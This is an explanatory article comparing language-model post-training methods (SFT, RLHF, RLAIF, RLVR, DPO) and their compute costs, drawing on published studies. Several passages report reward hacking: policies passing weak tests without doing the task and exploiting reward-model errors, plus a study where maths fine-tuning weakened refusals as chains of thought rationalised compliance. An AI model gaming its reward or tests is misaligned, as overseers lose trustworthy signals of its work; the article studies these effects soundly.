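# Post-training methods compared: supervised fine-tuning, RLHF, RLAIF and RLVR, and the compute each one takes

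## Background: what post-training is and the four methods compared

Post-training is all the training a language model goes through after it has learned to predict text. Developers use it to turn a system that continues documents into one that answers questions, writes working code and declines certain requests. Most of it relies on four methods: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They differ in where the training signal comes from, which largely determines what each method can teach and how much computation a developer can usefully put into it.

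Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, traces the word "post-training" to OpenAI and dates its first prominent public use to the release of GPT-4 in 2023. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI writes that a "post-training alignment process" improved the model's factuality and adherence to desired behaviour.

### From next-token prediction to a base model

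A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. To produce text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text until the response is complete.

Pretraining, the first training phase, sets these probabilities from a very large body of text. At every position in the text, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. Lambert says in *Lecture 1* that pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. According to OpenAI, pretraining a single model can occupy a supercomputer for months. The resulting model, before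 any post-training, is called the base model.

A base model may contain the answer to a question but not give it in a usable form. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a treaty on plant varieties and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which researchers post-trained from Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

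A base model may follow a direct question with more questions instead of answering it. In Hamish Ivison's course slides, *Language Model Post-Training*, the continuation of "What is 2+2?" begins with further exercises. The technical publisher O'Reilly explains that this is reasonable output for a model that continues text, because on an exam paper or a page of frequently asked questions, the text after a question is often another question. Users of early models worked around this by typing a few question-and-answer pairs first, so that an answer became the most likely continuation. OpenAI reported that even GPT-4's base model needed careful prompting of this kind to answer questions.

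### Four sources of a training signal

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example responses. A person or a stronger model writes a good response to a prompt, and training raises the probability of each token in that response. SFT uses the same training objective as pretraining and differs only in the text, which developers choose to show the behaviour they want.

In RLHF, the training signal comes from human comparisons. Labellers mark which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each response a score, and the main model is then trained to produce responses that score well.

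RLAIF replaces the human labellers with an AI model, which usually judges responses against written principles or a rubric. Its judgements can train a reward model, as in RLHF, or serve directly as the score.

RLVR scores each response by checking whether it succeeded, instead of relying on judgement. The verifier that does this may be a program, a test suite or an answer key. People still choose the tasks and write the tests, but no one rates the individual responses.

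Suppose a user asks a model to "write a function that sorts these dates" and supplies a list that includes 03/04/2025 and 21/12/2024. The second entry shows that the day comes first, since there is no twenty-first month. A function that sorts the entries as plain text will wrongly put April 2025 before December 2024. The four methods would treat the request as follows.

| Method | What happens with the request | Signal that reaches the model |
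|---|---|---|
| SFT | A programmer writes a correct function that reads the day first | The text of that function, token by token |
| RLHF | The model writes two functions and a labeller picks the better one | A score from a reward model that has learned from many such choices |
| RLAIF | An AI model compares the two functions under a written rule, such as "prefer code that handles malformed dates" | That model's verdict, either directly or through a reward model |
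| RLVR | A test program runs the function on several lists whose correct order it holds | 1 if every test passes, 0 otherwise |

These signals can rate the same code differently. A hurried labeller might approve a tidy, well-explained function that sorts the dates as text, but the tests would fail it. An unreadable function that gets the order right earns the full reward from the tests, because they don't check readability. SFT gives no credit to a correct function that differs from the programmer's, because the training program only compares tokens. Tests also check only the cases they include, so a policy that found a way to return the expected lists without sorting anything would get the same reward as one that sorted the dates correctly.

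The boundary between RLAIF and RLVR causes the most confusion, because developers often ask a language model to grade answers in mathematics or code. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt et al., 2026) reserves "strict RLVR" for rewards from an automatic verifier. It classes grading by a language model as a form of RLAIF, because the grade is still a judgement. By that definition, a single training run can mix methods. OpenAI described GPT-4's post-training as RLHF, but the run also used RLAIF, since part of the reward came, according to OpenAI, from a GPT-4 classifier that judged responses to safety-related prompts.

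Other papers classify the methods differently. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts current methods into the two families in its title, while *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that much of the literature still follows historical labels and discusses RLHF separately from RLVR. Sorting by source of signal makes it easier to estimate the compute a training run needs, because the source determines what else must run alongside the model. A learned reward model is another large network that has to process every response. Comparing an answer with a key takes almost no compute, though running a long test suite may take more.

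### How reinforcement learning changes a model

RLHF, RLAIF and RLVR all use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, but they differ in how they score the model's attempts. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses, so it will usually write eight different responses if it is given the same prompt eight times. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including any reasoning the policy writes out and any tools it uses. The reward is the numerical score given to a rollout.

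Besta and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop of three stages. First, the policy generates rollouts for a batch of prompts. Second, a reward model, an AI judge or a verifier assigns rewards to the rollouts. Third, the training program updates the policy's parameters, and the updated policy generates the next batch of rollouts. Lambert says a run repeats this loop thousands of times or more.

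The update itself follows a rule known as the policy gradient. In its simplest form it reads

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the rollout, θ is the policy's parameters, and π is the probability the policy assigns to that rollout. The gradient term (∇) is the direction to move the parameters to make the rollout more likely. The advantage *A* sets how far to move them, and whether in that direction or the opposite one. A simple way to compute *A* is to subtract the average reward of the batch or group from the rollout's reward.

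If three of eight rollouts for the date-sorting request pass the tests, the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Each passing rollout has an advantage of +0.625 and each failing one has −0.375, so the update makes the passing rollouts more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight passed or all eight failed, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a policy that already succeeds some of the time, which is one reason developers usually run SFT first.

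Two differences from SFT follow from the formula. The policy learns from its own attempts, including the bad ones, so it gets evidence about what to avoid as well as what to imitate. It also gets much less information per token, because a thousand-token example response gives SFT a thousand targets, while a rollout of the same length may receive only one reward. Lambert notes that in the simpler algorithms, every token in the rollout then gets the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the success.

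Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever the scoring method rewards, and a reward model only approximates what people want. RLHF therefore normally includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty, which reduces the reward when the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. For each response the policy writes, the training program subtracts the logarithm of the reference model's probability from the logarithm of the policy's, then averages these differences. A response that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model enters the average as log 2, or about 0.69. The program multiplies the average by a coefficient, β, and subtracts the result from the reward. With β at 0.1, the penalty for that response would be about 0.07. Lambert explains that a larger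 β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, while a smaller one lets it move further to increase its reward.

RLVR runs often omit the penalty. Lambert reports that many developers who adapted RLHF code for reasoning tasks have turned it off. A verifier gives the policy fewer errors to exploit than a learned score does, so the penalty is less necessary, although the policy can still exploit weak tests.

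### Compute, and what it buys

Developers measure the compute of a training run in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations it performs. A floating-point operation is a calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers that can have fractional parts. Engineers measure a chip's speed in operations per second. A developer has limited chips and time, so compute limits what it can train, and FLOP used for one stage are not available for another.

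Reinforcement learning uses a lot of that stock because the policy must generate its training material before it can learn from it. It does this one token at a time, which Besta and colleagues identify as the bottleneck in running time. The elaborate version of RLHF also uses four large models: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and a critic, which estimates the expected reward for an unfinished response. Rollouts can also be long. Lambert reproduces figures from Microsoft AI in which the median rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns on software-engineering tasks, compared with two minutes and one turn on instruction-following tasks.

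How developers divide compute between training stages is also evidence of which signal shapes a model most. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of the earlier GPT-3 model that OpenAI trained with SFT and RLHF. That training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. OpenAI said this was why it had limited ability to teach new capabilities and mostly "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do. GPT-4's results fit this view. OpenAI found that the base model and the RLHF model performed equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the base model did only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5, but after RLHF GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5.

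Compute share is only a rough guide to a stage's effect. OpenAI reported that labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion, so a small amount of well-targeted training changed how useful the model was to the people who judged it. A low share is therefore weak evidence that a stage left behaviour unchanged. It is better evidence that the stage added little new skill, but that inference comes from a period when post-training was light. Lambert, who had argued that post-training mainly draws out what a base model already contains, now thinks this is likely to hold only for lighter recipes. Post-training has since grown from 2% of pretraining compute to an estimated 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute by the end of 2026. Lambert cites the 55% figure from SemiAnalysis, and it is a share of a much wider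 total than the 2%.

A developer deciding where to use more compute needs to know how much each method can use before more stops helping. For pretraining, the effect of more compute can be predicted fairly well. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. Post-training has no equally settled rule, and Lambert describes the science of scaling it as still in its very early stages in 2026. There is also little reason to expect all four methods to have the same limit. SFT can run out of good examples, and a policy trained with RLHF can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. RLAIF depends on the quality of the judge. RLVR needs a steady supply of tasks that a program can check and that the policy solves only some of the time.

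## Supervised fine-tuning: training on examples

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest of the four methods. The model generates no rollouts and receives no reward during training, so what it learns depends almost entirely on the examples the developer supplies.

### The procedure

The developer first collects pairs, each with a prompt *x* and a response *y* that shows the desired behaviour. For a reasoning model, the response includes a chain of thought, the working that the model writes out before its answer.

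The training program joins each prompt to its response and runs the model over the combined text. It masks the prompt, which means that it leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss, because the model should learn to answer questions and not to write them. On the response tokens it minimises the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

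The program averages this over all the pairs. Here *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* in the response, and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is all the response tokens before it. A token the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The tokens with the lowest probabilities therefore have the most influence on training.

During training, the model predicts each next token from the example's text, which is usually correct, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch, known as exposure bias, among the method's built-in limits. On-policy distillation, a later alternative, avoids it by having a teacher model score text written by the model being trained.

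The developer also chooses the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, and the number of epochs, or passes through the data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open base model from Alibaba, on 20,480 maths problems with long chains of thought. They used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ that fell over the run, with 256 examples per update and eight epochs, for a total of 640 updates.

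These settings can change whether a dataset appears to help or harm a model. After one epoch, the model was much better at maths but had gained little in programming and science, and it followed instructions less well than before. By the eighth epoch it had passed the base model on all of these, so a developer who tested only the first epoch would have wrongly concluded that the data did harm outside maths. When the researchers doubled the learning rate, held it constant and ran 16 epochs, scores fell across most tests, including maths.

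### Where the examples come from

Human writers can demonstrate behaviour that no existing model shows, and they give the developer direct control over tone and policy. InstructGPT's SFT stage used human demonstrations partly because, in early 2022, there was no better assistant to copy. But people are slow and expensive, and they tend to leave out steps that a model needs for training. Ren and colleagues trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on short human solutions to maths problems and another on short solutions to the same problems by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 37.5% to 20.4% after training on the human solutions and rose to 40.3% after training on Qwen3-32B's. The difference reflects quality as much as authorship, because the human solutions came from an existing collection and some had missing steps, while the researchers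 kept only the Qwen3-32B solutions that reached the right answer.

The second source of examples is the model itself. In rejection sampling, the developer has the model write several responses to each prompt, discards those that fail a check and trains on the rest. According to Lambert, the Chinese developer DeepSeek did this between two rounds of reinforcement learning when it trained DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. The remaining responses already resemble the model's own writing, so training on them changes little else about its behavior. But the model has to solve a problem at least once to produce an example for training. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 72% chance of producing at least one correct response in 128 attempts, while one that succeeds on 0.1% has only a 12% chance.

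Distillation avoids this problem by taking the responses from a stronger model, the teacher, so that the student sees solutions it would not have found. Developers usually filter these responses as well. But a stronger teacher does not always give better data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on one correct response per maths question. The responses came either from the larger Qwen3-14B or from a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had already trained with reinforcement learning. Both sets improved maths performance by similar amounts, but the copy's responses worked better on twelve tests of general reasoning, and a mixture with 30% from the larger model worked best.

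Part of that gap may come from how the answers were scored. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with up to ten options per question, the student of Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%, far below random guessing. The scoring program probably could not read the format of its answers.

### What SFT teaches well

SFT is most reliable for features that every example shares, such as layout, tone, length and the syntax of a tool call. The model sees these features thousands of times, and they carry over to subjects the examples don't cover. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on short, tidy maths solutions, its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, rose from 64.2% to 71.7%. SFT suits tool syntax particularly well, because a call usually has only one correct form and one misplaced bracket can make it fail.

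A consistent format also lets reinforcement learning begin. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tried to run reinforcement learning on Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-11B without SFT, and every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses from which the verifier could not extract an answer, so there was nothing to reward. Very little SFT may be enough to fix this. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, had the same problem with other models and fixed it with ten SFT updates. Some base models need no SFT at all. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with reinforcement learning alone.

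Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) show in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that a model with a lower test score after SFT can be a better starting point for reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then RLVR, using more than a million GPU-hours, and tested them on seven maths benchmarks. In one group of runs on Llama 3 8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning.

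Two common choices raised scores after SFT but lowered them after RLVR. The first was training on the shortest examples, which brought quick gains but left models improving less under reinforcement learning. The second was training for eight epochs instead of two on the same data, probably because heavy repetition narrows the range of responses a model writes, and reinforcement learning needs that range to find better ones. Ren and colleagues got good results with eight epochs, but they evaluated the SFT model without further training. The right number of epochs depends on whether reinforcement learning will follow.

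Kang and colleagues found two better predictors: the loss on examples held out of training, and pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. For Llama 3 8B, ranking the candidates by pass@64 nearly matched their order after reinforcement learning (a rank correlation of 0.95, against 0.75 for the ordinary score). Pass@64 takes a lot of compute because it requires at least 64 responses to every problem. The held-out loss takes less compute but can't be used to compare models trained on different datasets. The study provides evidence for both measures only in maths.

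### Does SFT only memorise?

Chu and colleagues made the best-known case that reinforcement learning generalises and SFT does not. They used two tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values into an expression equal to 24. In a navigation task, it had to follow directions through city streets.

During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and the model navigated with compass directions. In the test, these cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the model had to use "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rule each time. Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used equal compute.

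| Task under the new rule | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card-game figures are shares of games won, and the navigation figures are shares of correct steps. Performance fell much more under SFT than it rose under reinforcement learning. The gain in the card game depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the verifier. It was about half a percentage point with one verification step and six points with ten.

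Lin and colleagues reproduced the collapse and then looked for its cause. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", then changed the prompt so that the moves were numbers or letters. Their Qwen model's success rate fell from 98% to zero. When the prompt asked for numbers but the program still accepted only the old words, the success rate was 93%. The model could still solve the puzzle, but it kept answering in the old words because the instructions had never varied in training.

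When each training example assigned random words to the four moves, success on the unseen versions rose from zero to between 84% and 92%. This did not help with harder puzzles, but adding chains of thought did. With both changes, the Qwen model solved 40% of the hardest puzzles, compared with 19% for plain SFT and 10% for reinforcement learning. However, the reinforcement learning baseline was weak in places. On Llama it reached only 43% on the ordinary puzzles, so beating it there is little evidence that SFT is the better method.

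Hou and colleagues had a different objection, that the usual comparison gives SFT far less data than reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning run used eight rollouts per question, while SFT used one. They enlarged the SFT dataset from about 15,000 responses to 39,000, to match the number of correct rollouts, and then to 138,000, to match the total. At the largest size, SFT equalled reinforcement learning on general reasoning. They attribute this to rare solution methods, which appear often enough to learn from only in a large dataset.

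Applied studies still report a gap between reinforcement learning (RL) and SFT. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that RL consistently beat SFT at translating legal texts. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalizes better in models that read images, and proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap.

Together, the replies refute the claim that SFT cannot generalise, but they do not show that a developer can skip reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues took their chains of thought from a model they had first trained with reinforcement learning on each task, and an RL-trained model produced 90% of the best large dataset in Hou and colleagues' experiments. In both cases, SFT transferred behaviour that another model had already learned through reinforcement learning.

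### Lost skills

SFT can weaken a model's existing skills while teaching it a new one. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct, a small model that already followed instructions, on maths, chemistry questions or tool use. For each task they trained dozens of models under different settings, some with SFT and some with reinforcement learning. They then tested the models' older skills on six unrelated benchmarks, in areas such as common sense, factual knowledge and programming. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task with little change in the older scores. When SFT reached similar accuracy, the older scores fell, most steeply in the models trained on maths.

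The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's responses to the new task had moved from those of the starting model π₀:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

This is a KL divergence like the one in the RLHF penalty, but taken in the other direction, so it averages over responses the starting model would write. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-classification experiment it explained 96%, while the size of the parameter changes explained at most 58%.

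Reinforcement learning changes the model less than SFT does because it trains on responses the model is already fairly likely to produce, while SFT trains it on whatever text the developer supplies, even text the model would be very unlikely to produce. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by sampling responses from the model as it trained and updating it only on the correct ones, which is rejection sampling with new samples at each step. This caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A method that used other models' text and also penalised wrong answers behaved like SFT, so learning from wrong answers was not what protected the older skills.

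A developer can use this result by choosing examples close to the model's own writing and tracking the divergence, which does not require testing old skills. The evidence comes from small models, and Shenfeld and colleagues say the relationship is unknown for frontier models. Those small models also had skills from earlier post-training. Ren and colleagues, who saw broad gains from training on a teacher's text, started from base models, which had fewer such skills to lose.

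### Unsupported claims, copied style and weaker refusals

SFT trains a model to reproduce the answers in its examples, whether or not the base model contains the relevant facts. Suppose an example gives 1873 as the year a small railway bridge opened, and the base model has no information about the bridge. Training still raises the probability of "1873". Over many such examples, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to learn a general habit of confidently giving a precise year, and the model will then do so for other bridges it has no information about. The habit shows up when the model is asked about obscure or invented things. Examples with answers like "I don't know" can help, but whoever writes them has to know which facts this particular model lacks.

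Some training data carries less of this risk. Ren and colleagues' model improved from 54.7% to 72.8% on HaluEval, a test of truthfulness, after training on maths. Maths solutions follow mostly from the problem, so they require few recalled facts.

Small models tend to copy only the look of good reasoning. When Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the same data, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing or got worse. The failure showed in the smaller models' responses, which stayed long and full of unproductive searching. The larger models' responses also grew long early in training, but they shortened as accuracy rose.

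Training on harmless material can also weaken a model's refusals. All three of the models that Ren and colleagues tested complied with harmful requests more often after SFT on maths solutions with long chains of thought. Training on the same solutions without the chains of thought weakened refusals much less. The models' chains of thought often justified complying, for instance on the grounds that a request served educational purposes. Such justifications appeared in 67% of responses to harmful requests, compared with 6% for the base model. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to work around obstacles and treated its own refusal as another obstacle. A developer therefore needs to repeat safety tests after SFT even when nothing in the dataset concerns safety.

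### How much compute SFT can use

SFT uses very little compute compared with pretraining. Training a given model on a token takes roughly the same compute in both stages, so the stages can be compared by token count. Ren and colleagues capped responses at 16,384 tokens. Even if every response had reached the cap, eight epochs would have come to about 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.05% of a 5-trillion-token pretraining run.

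In 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues went further and argued in *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment") that about a thousand well-chosen examples are enough. Chu and colleagues summarize its finding by calling SFT a "format teacher" for abilities the model already has. That view holds up reasonably well for format and tone, but less well for reasoning, where recent datasets contain tens or hundreds of thousands of traces.

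Even there, the first few thousand examples produce most of the improvement. In one of Ren and colleagues' comparisons, training on 2,500 examples for eight epochs raised the score on AIME 2024, a competition maths test, from 14.7% to 61.7%. Training on 20,000 examples for eight epochs took eight times the compute and brought the score to 66.0%. Repetition also helped more than variety when compute was held fixed: a single pass through 20,000 examples, which took the same compute as eight passes through 2,500, reached only 48.0%. But repetition eventually leads to overfitting, so the supply of good new examples limits SFT long before the supply of chips does.

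Distillation eases that limit by shifting the work to the teacher model. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter of the teacher, while training on it takes about 6 per parameter of the student. Hou and colleagues allowed their 14-billion-parameter teacher up to 128 attempts at each question to get one correct response. If a question took all 128, writing the attempts would have used about 85 times as much compute as training the 7-billion-parameter student once on the correct response, assuming all responses were the same length. Easy questions take far less compute. Similarly, Patel and AJ (2025) say in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that generating data for reinforcement learning will often require "giant amounts of inference".

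Someone also had to train the teacher, often with a long reinforcement learning run. The FLOP count of an SFT run on distilled data includes none of this, so it can be far lower than the total compute that produced the model's abilities.

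## RLHF: training on human preferences

In SFT, a model can learn only from responses that a person or another model has already written. In RLHF, people judge responses instead, which is usually easier than writing them. A labeller who could not draft a clear summary of a contract can often tell which of two summaries is clearer.

### From choices to a reward model

The developer starts with a model that has had some SFT and generates two or more responses to each prompt. Labellers mark the better response in each pair, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number for the whole response instead of a probability for each possible next token.

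The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons, connects these numbers to the choices. It makes the probability that a labeller prefers one response to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *y*_w is the response the labeller chose and *y*_l is the one the labeller rejected. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

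$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives one date-sorting function a score of 2.5 and another a score of 1.5. From this gap of 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller will choose the first function. If the labeller does, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller chooses the second, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Choosing the second function also changes the gap more, because the slope of the loss is 0.73 for that choice and 0.27 for the first.

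Adding 10 to every score for a prompt would leave the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the differences between scores. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), therefore describes the reward model as a proxy rather than an absolute measure of quality, and adds that the comparisons don't fully determine the scores of responses unlike those in the data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) still trains its reward models with this loss, and describes preference data as noisy and often based on language models' judgments.

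### Maximising the reward

Once the reward model is ready, the developer trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty, with the SFT model as the reference. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each batch of rollouts can move the policy. Rollouts take a long time to generate, so the training program makes several updates from each batch, and after the first update the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the rollouts. For each token, PPO computes the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability when the policy wrote it, and then maximises

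$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

If ε is 0.2 and a token's original probability is 0.10, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage improves the objective only until it reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability stops improving the objective at 0.08.

PPO uses a critic network to estimate advantages. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic and compares each response's reward with the average for the same prompt. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found little difference between the two methods' results. With four responses per prompt and a reward model of 32 billion parameters, the average score on five tests was 53.5 after PPO and 53.6 after GRPO.

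### DPO: skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without rollouts or a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. For any given reward, the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

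*Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. No one can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But solving the equation for the reward gives β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log *Z*(x), and the last term is the same for both responses to a prompt. It cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other, which leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

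$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

If β is 0.1 and training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 5 and lowered the rejected one's by 5, the gap is again 1, and the policy implies a 73% preference for the chosen response.

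*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, reported results similar to or better than PPO's with almost no tuning. Later comparisons favour PPO when the developer has the resources to run it. Hou, Du and colleagues cite a 2024 study led by Hamish Ivison that found significant advantages for PPO, but they say DPO and its relatives became popular among open-source developers because PPO needs more resources and is harder to train. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) tested methods that collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Updating the policy without a reward model did somewhat better than ordinary RLHF on a fixed dataset, but not as well as updating a reward model and the policy together.

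DPO therefore suits a developer who has a good set of comparisons but few chips, while PPO suits one who has enough compute to generate rollouts and wants to score the current policy's responses rather than an earlier model's. Many developers mix the two. In the multi-round recipes that Lambert describes, developers generate new responses in each round, score them with a reward model or an AI judge, and then apply DPO, PPO or rejection sampling.

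### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three stages OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Most later recipes are based on these stages. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations. For the reward model, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons. The last stage, PPO, used 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels and a β of 0.02, and generated 256,000 rollouts, or about eight per prompt.

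The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because a larger one trained less stably and would have greatly increased the compute for PPO. The reward model's accuracy was close to the limit set by the labels, since labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on one group of labellers predicted that group's preferences with 72% accuracy and other labellers' preferences with 70%.

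Labellers preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. On tasks where the response should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

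PPO also lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Making the KL penalty 100 times stronger did not restore them. OpenAI reversed most of the decline by mixing pretraining text into the updates, and called this variant PPO-ptx.

Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the labels. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that no one could predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because their instructions told labellers to reward responses that acknowledged uncertainty, and the reward model learned to favour hedging in general.

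They report compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Stage (175-billion-parameter model) | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (GPT-3) | 3,640 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100% |
| SFT | 4.9 | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.13% |
| PPO-ptx | 60 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.65% |

The two post-training stages together took 1.8% as much compute as pretraining, which is where OpenAI's "less than 2%" figure comes from. The table leaves out the reward model, but including it would barely change the total. Even if all 33,000 prompts had nine responses and each filled the 2,000-token limit, training a 6-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 0.25 petaflop/s-days.

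Much of the 60 petaflop/s-days may have gone to training on pretraining data rather than to reinforcement learning. PPO-ptx used eight pretraining examples for every rollout, about two million in total. If each example filled the 2,000-token limit, training on them would have taken about 50 petaflop/s-days, leaving about 10 for generating rollouts, scoring them and learning from them. By that estimate, reinforcement learning itself took about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining.

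### Over-optimisation

PPO trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, but some responses score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. After enough training, the policy exploits these errors more often and does worse at what people wanted. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

The researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge the policy throughout training would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train smaller proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. As training went on, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose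 at first and then fell.

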